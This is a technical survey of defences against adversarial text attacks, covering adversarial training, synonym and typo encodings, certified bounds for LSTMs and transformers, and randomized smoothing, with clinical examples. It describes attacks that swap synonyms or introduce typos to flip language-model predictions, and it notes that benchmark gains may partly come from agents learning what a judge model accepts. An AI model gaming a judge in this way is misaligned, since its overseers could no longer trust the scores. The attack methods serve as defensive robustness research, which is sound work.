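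No simple formula gives the altered table of measurements that most increases a neural network's loss, so training searches for it in gradient steps. Each step computes how the loss changes with every entry, moves each entry slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. After several steps, the table usually produces a high loss, though not necessarily the highest possible.

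Steps that also change the filled-in entries in the hourly table may train the model to resist tables that no hospital could produce, perhaps making it less accurate on real ones. A more realistic version would change only the real readings and refill the gaps after every step.

### Searching through words

Exhaustive search is infeasible for text. A 50-word passage with five choices for each word, counting the original, has 5⁵⁰ versions, or about 9 × 10³⁴. A computer testing a billion per second would need around 3 × 10¹⁸ years. Typos allow even more options per word. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) counted 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable" when an attacker can make one small spelling change to each word.

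Training therefore relies on a partial search or on steps in the space of word vectors. A greedy search that tries each replacement on its own takes 50 × 4 = 200 queries for the 50-word passage. This is fast for one attack but slow when training repeats it for thousands of texts. The search can also miss replacements that work only in combination.

A gradient step moves all the word vectors at once. Text-FGM then looks for the nearest real word, but training can skip this step and use the shifted vectors directly. The model may then learn to resist vectors that match no word, even though attackers can only submit words. For typos, Jones and colleagues say that gradient search doesn't work with BERT, because a misspelling can split into a different number of word fragments than the original, so there is no fixed list of vectors to move.

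### Old examples and fresh attacks

A cheaper shortcut is to generate altered texts once and add them to the training data. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, used this as a baseline. They ran PWWS, the synonym attack based on word influence, to produce altered examples equal to 10 percent of the training set. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a convolutional network that sorts news articles into four topics:

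| Test | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean articles | 92.3 | 92.2 |
| PWWS examples made for the original model | 37.5 | 86.5 |
| PWWS run afresh against each model | 37.5 | 52.0 |

Retraining corrected most of the model's errors on the old adversarial examples, but running the same attack again found many new examples. Testing only on the old examples would have made the defence look far stronger than it was.

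On film reviews, the retrained convolutional network scored only 5.3 percent under PWWS. Yet *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports 72.1 percent for adversarial training on the same collection of reviews, also with a convolutional network and PWWS. Papers can use the term "adversarial training" for very different defences, and these two experiments used different networks and training procedures. The cause of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the small, fixed set of examples in the earlier experiment is a likely one.

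### One code for a group of synonyms

Wang, Jin and colleagues' own defence, the Synonym Encoding Method, avoids the search by removing the differences that an attacker would exploit. If "pain", "ache" and "discomfort" all become "pain" before the text reaches the model, swapping one for another has no effect. The method builds its codes as follows:

1. It goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word, skipping any word that already has a code.
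2. It finds up to ten words within a distance of 0.5, using word vectors that researchers have adjusted to push opposites apart.
3. If any of these neighbours has a code, the word takes the code of the nearest such neighbour. Otherwise the word becomes its own code.
4. Any neighbours still without a code receive the same one.

The model then trains normally on the encoded text. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent, with and without the encoder:

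| Task | Clean, ordinary | Clean, encoded | PWWS, ordinary | PWWS, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.3 | 89.5 | 40.7 | 89.3 |
| News topics | 94.6 | 94.1 | 68.0 | 88.5 |
| Question topics | 77.7 | 76.2 | 34.3 | 66.8 |

The attack tests used only 200 texts per model and task, so small differences mean little. Wang, Jin and colleagues also built the synonym sets for all methods, apparently including the attacks, from the same adjusted vectors. The attacker therefore chose mostly from words that the encoder had already merged. An attack with a medical thesaurus could find synonyms that the encoder had not merged.

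Groups of close words overlap. Suppose "pain", "discomfort", "unease" and "anxiety" lie in a row in the vector space, each close only to the words next to it. If they are also in that order from most to least frequent, all four receive the code "pain", and the model can no longer distinguish pain from anxiety. If "anxiety" is instead the second most frequent, it receives its own code, which "unease" then shares, while "discomfort" has the code "pain". An attacker can then still change the model's input by replacing "discomfort" with "unease".

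Wang, Jin and colleagues argue that the lost distinctions matter little. When they replaced 10 percent of the words in news articles with random ones, the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network fell by only 2.4 percent. But an article about football contains many words that reveal its topic, whereas a clinical fact may depend on a single word.

### One code for words that share a typo

Jones and colleagues' method, Robust Encodings, groups words by spelling rather than meaning. The attacker can insert, delete or substitute one letter in every word, or swap two neighbouring letters, but can't change the first or last letter. Two words are linked if they share a possible typo, as "at" and "abet" share "aet".

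Putting all linked words in one group gives the strongest protection but merges many unrelated words. Jones and colleagues therefore look for groups that score well on

Φ = γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab

Stab, for stability, is higher when a word's typos map to fewer codes. Fid, for fidelity, is higher when words keep their own codes, and γ, set to 0.3, balances the two. Both terms weight words by frequency. If a text contains only two distinct words, merging them into one code lowers Fid by 0.5 when they are equally common, but only by 0.18 when one accounts for 90 percent of uses. The method therefore tends to merge rare words into common ones.

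A text usually has so few possible encodings that a program can test them all. In a set of film review sentences, every permitted typo led to the same encoding for 66 percent of the texts. The defence is therefore certified against these typos, unlike the alternatives. The table shows BERT's average accuracy, in percent, over six language tasks:

| Defence | Clean | Under a search attack | On every permitted typo |
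|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 6.6 | unknown |
| Random typos added to training | 83.1 | 12.2 | unknown |
| Spelling corrector | 78.2 | 35.3 | unknown |
| Robust Encodings | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The guarantee lowers clean accuracy by 10.1 points on average, and by 15.5 points on one of the entailment tasks. The loss could be larger on clinical text, where words with opposite meanings can share a typo. For example, deleting the "r" from "hypertension" and changing the first "o" in "hypotension" to an "e" both produce "hypetension". If the method gives both words the same code, the model cannot tell high blood pressure from low. If it gives them separate codes, the typo gets the code of the more common word, so an attacker can use it to make the model read the less common diagnosis as the other.

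The encoding does not protect against synonyms, inserted sentences or two edits to the same word. Jones and colleagues built a separate version for words whose inner letters can appear in any order, and it scored 81.4 percent. Each new type of change needs its own groups, but one set can serve many tasks.

### Training on mixtures of synonyms

The Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble of Zhou and colleagues keeps the words distinct and trains the model on blends of their vectors. For a word with m synonyms, counting itself, the model receives

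v = β₁e₁ + β₂e₂ + … + βₘeₘ

where the e's are the synonyms' vectors and the weights β are positive and add up to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of proportions. One setting makes most draws nearly a single word, and another makes them close to an even average.

Training then searches for harmful blends. In the earlier invented example, the note's risk score was 0.80 with "pain", 0.62 with "ache" and 0.48 with "discomfort". If each word affected the score in proportion to its weight, weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would give a score of 0.73, and shifting them to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would lower it to 0.64. Gradient steps on the weights find such shifts while keeping the blend in the region between the words. The paper's printed formula subtracts the gradient's length, which is the same for every weight, so the blend would not change. The intended step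 presumably uses the gradient's direction.

The training blends also include synonyms of synonyms. To make a prediction, the model averages its outputs over 16 random blends around each word it receives. If an attacker has replaced "pain" with "discomfort", these blends include synonyms of "discomfort" that may not be synonyms of "pain", so training has to cover them too.

The strongest test used a genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly mutates and combines the most harmful. Accuracy in percent was:

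| Training | Film reviews (LSTM), clean | Film reviews, attacked | Entailment (BERT), clean | Entailment, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 19.9 |
| Random synonym replacement | 89.7 | 8.1 | 89.9 | 27.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.6 | 32.0 | 89.4 | 58.2 |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 88.2 | 77.2 | 89.3 | 61.6 |

The large advantage on the LSTM shrinks to 3.4 points on BERT. The BERT result matters more for clinical text because models such as ClinicalBERT build on BERT. Under PWWS, random replacement did slightly better than the ensemble on BERT, with 72.7 percent against 71.7 percent.

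Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. On film reviews, accuracy under the genetic attack fell by 45 points without synonyms of synonyms, by 34.6 without the gradient search, and by 9.4 without averaging over several blends, so most of the resistance comes from training.

The method trains the model to give the same answer throughout each region, without erasing any words from the input. If a synonym of a synonym has a different clinical meaning, the model learns to ignore that difference. Giving these more distant words greater weight generally improved resistance but reduced accuracy on unaltered text, in one setting from 85.6 to 81.6 percent. The training does not cover typos, deleted words or replacements from outside the synonym sets.

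### Hiding medical terms during training

Masking removes words from some training texts so that the model has to use the rest. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) applied masking to a model that labels medical articles by type, such as randomised trial or case report. The baseline model sometimes relied on an article's subject. It missed one randomised trial of anaesthetics for eye surgery even though the text contained "randomized".

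The data covered 166,192 articles and 61 labels. In half of the training texts, software replaced drugs, diseases, body parts and other medical terms with markers for their type. Ming and colleagues also tried domain-adversarial training, in which a second classifier learns to identify the article's subject from the main network's features while the main network learns to make this harder. "Adversarial" here refers to the two parts of the network, not to an attacker.

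To test the models, they replaced every medical term in the selected categories with a different concept of the same type and then randomly deleted, inserted or swapped words. "Colorectal cancer", for instance, might become a bladder tumour, while a case-control study remained a case-control study. The results, with F1 calculated over all labels together, were:

| Training | F1, clean | F1, altered | Correct labels lost | Training hours |
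|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% | 11.25 |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% | 11.25 |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% | 19.8 |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% | 19.8 |

Masking provided almost all of the improvement without adding training time. For randomised trials, it nearly halved the fall in F1, from 0.192 to 0.101. Masking every training text gave an F1 of 0.661 on clean texts and 0.591 on altered ones, which was worse than masking half.

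The test favours masking because the same software and categories determined which terms to hide in training and which to replace in testing. It also used random replacements instead of searching for the most harmful ones, so the paper's "attack success rate", shown here as correct labels lost, is an error rate under random changes. Masking encourages the model to rely on the words that describe a study's method, and an attacker could alter those words.

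Masking medical terms suits this task because an article's subject shouldn't determine its type. But for predicting death or readmission, the diagnoses are part of the evidence, and a model that learned to ignore them would be much less useful.

### Choosing which patients to train on

In *Learning from the Good Ones*, a forerunner of ROAST, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) trained attack detectors only on the patients whose data were hardest to attack. They did not change the glucose prediction model. Adversarial training, by contrast, concentrates on the inputs most likely to fool the model.

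The data came from 12 people with type 1 diabetes, with readings about every five minutes for eight weeks. The simulated attacker changes glucose readings sent over Bluetooth so that an LSTM predicts high blood sugar, which could lead to an insulin overdose. At each time step, the method scores the harm as

R = S · (y − f)²

where y is the prediction from the real readings, f is the prediction under attack, and S reflects the danger of the error. Changing a normal prediction of 90 mg/dL to a high one of 210 has an S of 32 and scores 32 × 120² = 460,800. Changing a low prediction to a high one by the same amount scores twice as much. Elnawawy and colleagues chose the values of S without specialists and list this as a limitation.

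They grouped patients by how these scores changed over time and found three who were less vulnerable. Training on those three instead of all 12 had the following effects, as relative changes:

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | +27.5% | −5% | +7.3% |
| One-class support vector machine | +16.8% | +7.5% | +10.9% |
| MAD-GAN (a neural network) | no change | no change | no change |

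MAD-GAN already found every altered reading, so its recall couldn't improve, but it needed 75 percent less training data. For all three detectors, training on the chosen patients also gave recall at least as high as the average from ten random draws of three patients.

The gain may partly reflect how the attack works. Every altered reading was above 125 mg/dL in fasting patients or 180 mg/dL after a meal, and two of the three chosen patients had the highest shares of normal readings in their groups. A detector trained on few high readings will tend to flag them, whether an attacker or diabetes caused them. Patients with poorly controlled blood sugar could therefore receive most of the false alarms. The study used the same attack to choose the patients and to test the detectors, so its results don't show how well the detectors handle unfamiliar attacks.

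### Training agents to notice missing evidence

Clinicians at some hospitals may soon get records through language-model agents, which write and run database queries over several steps. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment for testing and training these agents, built from MIMIC-IV, with 5,486 pairs of questions. Each pair has a clean question that the records can answer and a noisy version that they can't, because one condition has been changed. One noisy question asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium exceeded 6.0 mmol/L. An agent reported a dose from 09:00, although the high potassium result came at 10:00 and no insulin followed it.

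Across seven large models, the mean success rate fell from 62.2 percent on clean questions to 37.9 percent on noisy ones. To succeed on a noisy question, an agent has to decline to answer and show evidence of what is missing. GPT-4.1 declined 80.6 percent of the noisy questions, but only 35.3 percent of those refusals included adequate evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same on clean questions (83.4 and 82.4 percent), but 58.4 and 37.1 percent on noisy ones.

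This tests resistance to noise, not to an attacker. A fixed procedure changes the questions but not the records, and it doesn't search for the version most likely to mislead a particular model. The correct response also changes from an answer to a refusal.

Training improved smaller models a great deal, though not reliably. The table gives success on clean and noisy questions, in percent, for two of them:

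| Stage | Qwen3-14B, clean | Qwen3-14B, noisy | Llama-3.1-8B, clean | Llama-3.1-8B, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.1 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Extra instructions only | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Training on successful examples | 42.4 | 34.7 | 52.5 | 31.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning (PPO) | 70.4 | 62.6 | 25.1 | 23.1 |

The mix of examples also mattered. Qwen3-8B learned almost nothing about noisy questions from clean examples alone, or about clean questions from noisy examples alone. With the same number of examples, a mixture gave about 30 percent on each type of question.

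Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. With a different reinforcement learning method, Qwen3-14B improved on five outside benchmarks, from 35.4 to 51.2 percent on one but only from 6.8 to 9.0 percent on the hardest. But Qwen3-4B fell from 78.9 to 33.7 percent on a test of school mathematics. One language model, with the same settings, judged answers both during reinforcement learning and in the final evaluation, so some of the gain could come from learning what that judge accepts.

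### Cost and unfamiliar attacks

Adversarial training with ten gradient steps per example takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training, because every step requires its own pass through the network. The Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble also adds computation after training, since each prediction requires 16 runs of the model. The encoders take much less computation, with only a table lookup for each word.

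The defences also depend on knowing what the attacker will change. "Discomfort" and "discomfrt" could both replace "pain", but a synonym encoder built from a dictionary may not recognise the misspelling, and a typo encoder treats the synonym as a separate word. Running the typo encoder before the synonym encoder could handle both, but their mistakes would add up because words merged in the first step stay merged in the second. The combination would still not protect against an attacker who deletes the word.

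The tests of these text defences date from 2019 and 2020 and use general English, with BERT as the largest model. They are weak evidence that the defences would work on long clinical notes or with today's much larger language models. The newer medical studies test random changes, impossible questions or one known attack, so they don't show how well training protects against an attacker who adapts to it.

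## Proving robustness by bounding the network's outputs

Adversarial training searches for harmful versions of a text but can miss some. Bounding methods instead calculate a lower and an upper bound on each class's score across all permitted versions. If the correct class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, no permitted change can alter the prediction. The calculation covers all the versions together, so it works even when there are too many to test one by one.

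*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) adapted interval bound propagation from image classifiers to text. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues used it on film reviews with a median of 10³¹ permitted versions per review.

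### Boxes around synonyms

Take a note with a single word, "pain", which an attacker may replace with "ache" or "discomfort". Each word has a vector of two numbers, a and b, and the network computes two scores:

high risk = max(0, 2a + b − 0.2)

low risk = max(0, b − a + 0.3)

The expressions inside the brackets form a linear layer. The step that replaces negative results with zero is called a ReLU. These are invented values for the three words, with the box that encloses them in the last row:

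| Word | a | b | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pain | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| ache | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| discomfort | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Box | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 2.0 | 0 to 0.5 |

Both weights in the high-risk score are positive, so its lowest value, 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8, comes from the lowest a and b. In the low-risk score, a has a negative weight, so the highest value, 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5, comes from the lowest a and the highest b. Its lowest value is −0.3, which the ReLU turns into 0. Since 0.8 is greater than 0.5, the prediction of high risk is certified for all three words.

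For a layer Wx + c whose inputs lie between l and u, the rule is

lowest output = W⁺l + W⁻u + c

highest output = W⁺u + W⁻l + c

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The results are the input bounds for the next layer. In a longer text each word has its own box, so the work grows with the number of words and not with the number of combinations.

Jia and colleagues added bounding rules for LSTMs and attention layers. An LSTM multiplies pairs of numbers that each lie in a known interval, and the smallest and largest possible products are always among the four products of the intervals' endpoints. In an attention layer, a word's weight is highest when its own score is at its upper bound and all the other scores are at their lower bounds.

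### Where the bounds become loose

A model can be robust even though the calculation fails to prove it. Double the weights and the constant in the low-risk score, so that it becomes max(0, 2b − 2a + 0.6). The three words now have low-risk scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, still well below their high-risk scores. But the upper bound is 1.0, which is above 0.8, so the certificate fails. Comparing the smallest margin between the two scores shows where the precision went:

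| Calculation | Smallest margin |
|---|---|
| The three real words | 0.6 |
| Every point in the box | 0.2 |
| Separate bounds on each score | −0.2 |

The first loss occurs because the box includes the point (0.4, 0.6), which matches no word. The second occurs because intervals do not record how the two scores depend on the same inputs. The high-risk score is lowest at (0.4, 0.2) and the low-risk score is highest at (0.4, 0.6), but a word cannot be at both points.

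In a recurrent network these losses can build up at every step. For example, a network might keep two numbers and rotate them by 45 degrees at each step, which returns them to their starting values after eight steps. Interval bounds have to enclose each rotated box in a new upright one √2 times as wide, so after eight steps they are 16 times too wide. After 48 steps, one for each hour of the intensive-care table, they would be nearly 17 million times too wide. An LSTM keeps its outputs between −1 and 1, so the bounds on them cannot grow without limit, but they can widen until they exclude almost none of that range.

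Depth also makes interval bounds looser. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives no certified result for them on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too loose to use.

### Training on the worst-case bound

Ordinary networks almost never pass the test, so Jia and colleagues trained theirs to pass it. For each text, training minimises

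(1 − κ) · L + κ · L_worst

where L is the ordinary loss, L_worst is the highest loss that the bounds allow, and κ sets the balance. Unlike the loss that adversarial training finds by searching, L_worst can never be too low, though it may be too high if the bounds are loose. Minimising it therefore encourages the network both to resist changes and to have tight bounds.

Training started with small boxes and gradually enlarged them. Using full-size boxes from the start reduced certified accuracy by 5 points. Before drawing the boxes, the network transformed the word vectors with a learned layer, so that synonyms could move into positions that a box encloses more tightly. Without this layer, Jia and colleagues could not get a convolutional network above 52.2 percent certified accuracy on their development data.

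They tested the models on 1,000 reviews from IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The attack was a genetic search, like the one used to test the Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble. Results in percent were:

| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Convolutional | Random synonyms added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
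| Convolutional | Worst-case bound | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| LSTM | Random synonyms added | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| LSTM | Worst-case bound | 64.7 | 63.0 |

For the convolutional network trained on the bound, true robust accuracy on these reviews is between 74.2 and 75.0 percent, so robustness is unresolved for only eight reviews in 1,000. The LSTM did worse, which Jia and colleagues attribute partly to the bound becoming looser over the network's many sequential steps.

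The convolutional network's clean accuracy fell from 89 to 81 percent, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as usual. However, certifying the 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, compared with over three hours for the genetic attack.

Jia and colleagues also considered giving all synonyms the same code, as the Synonym Encoding Method does. Linking every word to its neighbours, and to their neighbours in turn, would have put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A box avoids this because it covers only a word's own synonyms.

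The guarantee depends on how the synonyms were chosen. Each word had at most eight, found using word vectors adjusted to separate antonyms, and a language model removed any that made the sentence too improbable.

### Attackers who can change only a few letters

A box around every word allows for an attacker who replaces the whole text, which is far too pessimistic if the attacker can make only three changes. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues instead list every version of the text with a single change and move each one three times as far from the original in vector space. A text with three changes is the average of three of these stretched points, so any convex shape that contains all the stretched points also contains that text. The method finds the highest and lowest outputs of the first layer over the stretched points, then uses ordinary intervals for the remaining layers.

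They tested small convolutional networks on sentences from film reviews, where the attacker could replace up to three letters with neighbours on the keyboard. A sentence had at most 1.4 million permitted versions, few enough to check them all. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Training | Clean | Under the HotFlip attack | On every permitted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
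| Random typos added | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Worst-case bound | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

In the full check, adversarial training's robust accuracy was only about a third of its accuracy under the attack, although it looked like the best defence when judged by the attack alone. A proof helped most where the attack had the most versions to search. The two training methods differed much less on synonyms, where a sentence had at most 5,136 versions, with adversarial training at 74.6 percent and training on the bound at 76.5 percent.

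### An error in the WordDP paper

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) introduced WordDP, a certified defence based on differential privacy, in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*. They write that interval bound propagation "does not provide any certification condition" and later list it among defences without a certified guarantee.

Interval bounds prove that no text in the perturbation set can change the prediction if the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score. This proof holds with certainty, whereas certificates that rely on random sampling, including WordDP's, have a small chance of being wrong. The WordDP paper describes interval bounds as unusable for models that read individual characters, but Huang, Stanforth and colleagues had already used them to certify such models.

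The mistake affects the comparison between methods. For interval-trained models, Wang and colleagues report only accuracy under attack (72.2 percent on IMDB) and omit certified accuracy, so a reader could conclude that WordDP had only one certified competitor.

### Linear bounds for recurrent networks

Instead of a single number, a tighter method keeps each bound as a linear formula in the inputs, which preserves some of the relationships that intervals lose. It can certify the example that failed above. The high-risk score is positive throughout the box, so its ReLU has no effect. The input to the low-risk ReLU, z = 2b − 2a + 0.6, runs from −0.6 to 1.0, and over that range the ReLU never rises above the straight line 0.625(z + 0.6). The margin is therefore at least

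(2a + b − 0.2) − 0.625(2b − 2a + 1.2) = 3.25a − 0.25b − 0.95

The lowest value in the box is 0.2, at a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. This is positive, so the prediction is certified. The linear bound recovers all the precision lost by using separate intervals, but not the precision lost because the box includes points that match no word.

*POPQORN* (2019) extends this idea to recurrent networks, including LSTMs. LSTMs are difficult to bound because they multiply gates by stored values, and the product of two uncertain numbers forms a curved surface. POPQORN encloses this surface between a plane above and a plane below, then carries the resulting formulas back through the time steps until they depend only on the input.

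POPQORN searches for good planes by gradient descent, which takes time. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) consider it too inefficient for a network made up largely of such products. Cert-RNN is another method for recurrent networks. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) say that Cert-RNN, POPQORN and interval bounds work only for networks with few, small layers and have low accuracy on large datasets.

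### Linear bounds for transformers

An attention layer multiplies vectors from different words to decide how much weight each word receives, and then multiplies those weights by further vectors. An attacker's change can affect both sides of each product. Shi and colleagues replaced the search for planes with a formula. If x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y, then

l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y

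Attention lets every word influence every other, so tracing a bound back through all positions is slow. Shi and colleagues compute the bounds forwards through attention layers and backwards through the rest, which reduces the computation in the backward part by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Their bounds were much tighter than interval bounds.

The formula always uses the same plane, although a second one is equally valid and sometimes better. Let x lie between 1 and 3 and y between 2 and 4. The two upper planes are 4x + y − 4 and 2x + 3y − 6:

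| x | y | Product | First plane | Second plane | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Any weighted average of the planes is also a valid upper bound, so a poor choice of weights can only make the bound looser. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses gradient descent to adjust the weights until the final margin becomes positive or the search ends without success. This brings back some of the computation that Shi and colleagues had avoided.

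They compared the methods on 1,400 tasks by finding the largest change to one word's vector that each could certify. With one layer, the results were similar. With six layers, the optimised weights certified changes up to about 3.6 times as large as the method of Shi and colleagues did. The optimised weights did worse on only one of the 1,400 tasks.

These changes are measured as L1 distances in vector space. A certificate covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within the certified radius. A larger radius is therefore an improvement, but the radius alone does not show how many real substitutions are safe. The tests also changed only one word at a time, whereas Jia and colleagues certified reviews against changes to every word.

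### Counting character edits

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify models against inserted, deleted and substituted characters. They argue that interval methods cannot handle insertions and deletions directly because they assume a text of fixed length. Zhang and colleagues, however, say that these methods cover both operations. A wide enough box around every position could in principle include a text whose words have all shifted by one place, but the bounds would probably be too loose to certify much.

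The new method, LipsLev, bounds how fast the output can change. Let g be the margin between the correct class and a rival, and let G be the most that one edit can change it. G is called a Lipschitz constant. After k edits the margin has fallen by at most kG, so the number of edits the model can certainly withstand is

⌊g / G⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the smallest result over all the rivals counts.

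G exists because a convolutional network slides the same small filters along the text and adds up the results. Inserting a letter shifts everything after it, but the filters produce the same values at the shifted positions, so only the few windows around the edit change the sum. G is the product of the largest change that one edit can make to the character vectors, the size of the filters in each layer, and the distance between the final weights of the two classes. If these are 0.5, 2 and 0.8 in a network with one layer of filters, G is 0.8. A margin of 1.9 then gives 1.9 / 0.8 ≈ 2.4, so the prediction is safe against two edits.

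On short film reviews, ordinary training led to values of G between 129 and 2,850, depending on the norm, and certified nothing. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide the output of each layer by its own bound during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. The table shows their results in percent. For each dataset it uses the norm with which LipsLev certified the most texts at one edit:

| Dataset | Clean | One edit, every version tested | One edit, intervals | One edit, LipsLev | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, LipsLev |
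|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| Fake news | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 52.2–59.8 | 5.9 |

The model under attack scored 59.8 percent in the IMDB row with the norm used for the rest of that row, and 52.2 percent with the L1 norm. The fake news results come from only 50 articles, while the other results come from about 1,000 texts or slightly fewer.

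LipsLev's main advantage is speed. It certified a news article in about 0.01 seconds, while the interval method took 32 seconds. Testing every version of an article with one edit took 29 seconds, so the interval method was slower than exhaustive testing and certified fewer articles. But the interval method certified almost twice as many IMDB reviews as LipsLev, and with another norm it certified 33.9 percent of the short reviews. At two edits, exhaustive testing was no longer practical, and only LipsLev could give a result.

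Limiting G greatly reduced clean accuracy. On the short reviews, networks with ordinary training reached 86 to 89 percent on validation data, while those with a limited G reached 63 to 67 percent. Always giving the same answer would score 55.7 percent.

In medicine, a certificate that covers two character edits can have the same problem as a faulty synonym set, because it requires the same prediction for "hypertension" and "hypotension", which have opposite meanings.

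### Model sizes and clinical notes

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. The main LipsLev tests in 2025 used one convolutional layer with 100 filters, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still describes LipsLev as a method for convolutional classifiers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three reasons why LipsLev does not extend easily to transformers. A standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Modern transformers usually read word fragments, and a single edit can change how a word is split. Transformers that instead read individual characters do poorly on tasks such as classifying film reviews.

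Linear bounds work on larger models. Liu and colleagues tested them on transformers with up to six layers and vectors of 512 numbers, and on TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of BERT. The standard BERT has twelve layers, and today's large language models are far bigger.

The results above come from reviews, news articles and general English, so they do not show how many clinical notes these methods could certify. Length alone would not prevent a note from being certified, because ClinicalBERT's formula for combining the risks of a summary's pieces never gives a lower result when one piece's risk rises. Bounds on the pieces therefore give bounds on the whole. If four pieces have risks between 0.15 and 0.25 and a fifth between 0.10 and 0.60, the combined risk lies between 0.14 and 0.40. The summary would be certified as low risk at a threshold of 0.5, even though the fifth piece's risk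 might exceed that threshold.

The hard part is getting useful bounds for each piece from a twelve-layer network. Medical synonyms also often differ in length. Replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" turns two words into one, so a certificate for word-by-word substitutions would not cover it.

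## Proving robustness by randomly deleting or replacing words

Bounds computed layer by layer become loose in a network as deep as BERT. Randomised smoothing avoids this because its proof doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. The defender makes many random variants of a note, classifies each one, and takes the most frequent answer. If an attacker changes only a few words, the altered note produces much the same variants as the original, so it may be possible to prove that the most frequent answer hasn't changed.

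### A certificate from random deletion

Take an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier. Delete each word of a note x independently with probability d, and let p_c(x) be the probability that f gives class c to the words that remain. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the highest p_c(x)

Suppose an attacker substitutes r words to produce x′. To compare the two notes, delete the same positions from both. Here the attacker has changed "reports chronic back pain" to "reports chronic back ache":

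| Positions kept | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | reports back | reports back |
| 2 | chronic | chronic |
| 3 and 4 | back pain | back ache |

Whenever the altered word disappears, the same text remains and f gives the same class. All r substituted words disappear with probability d^r. The answers can differ only in the other cases, so

|p_c(x) − p_c(x′)| ≤ 1 − d^r

With two classes, the prediction cannot change while the top probability p stays above one half. The certificate therefore holds if

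p − (1 − d^r) > ½, or d^r > 1.5 − p

If d = 0.9 and p = 0.98, the right-hand side is 0.52. Since 0.9⁶ = 0.531 and 0.9⁷ = 0.478, the certificate covers six substitutions but not seven.

An attack with seven substitutions might still fail. The proof assumes that even one surviving altered word will fool the classifier, but *RobustMask* (2025), which applies random masking to models that rank texts, argues that a few such words are usually not enough.

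Deleting more words allows a larger certificate but leaves the model less to read. Even if the base classifier gave the same answer every time (p = 1), d^r would have to exceed 0.5, which sets a ceiling:

| Deletion rate | Average words left from a 200-word note | Most substitutions a certificate can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 68 |

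Ordinary models do poorly on such fragments, so researchers usually train the base classifier on randomly shortened texts.

### Estimating the probability by sampling

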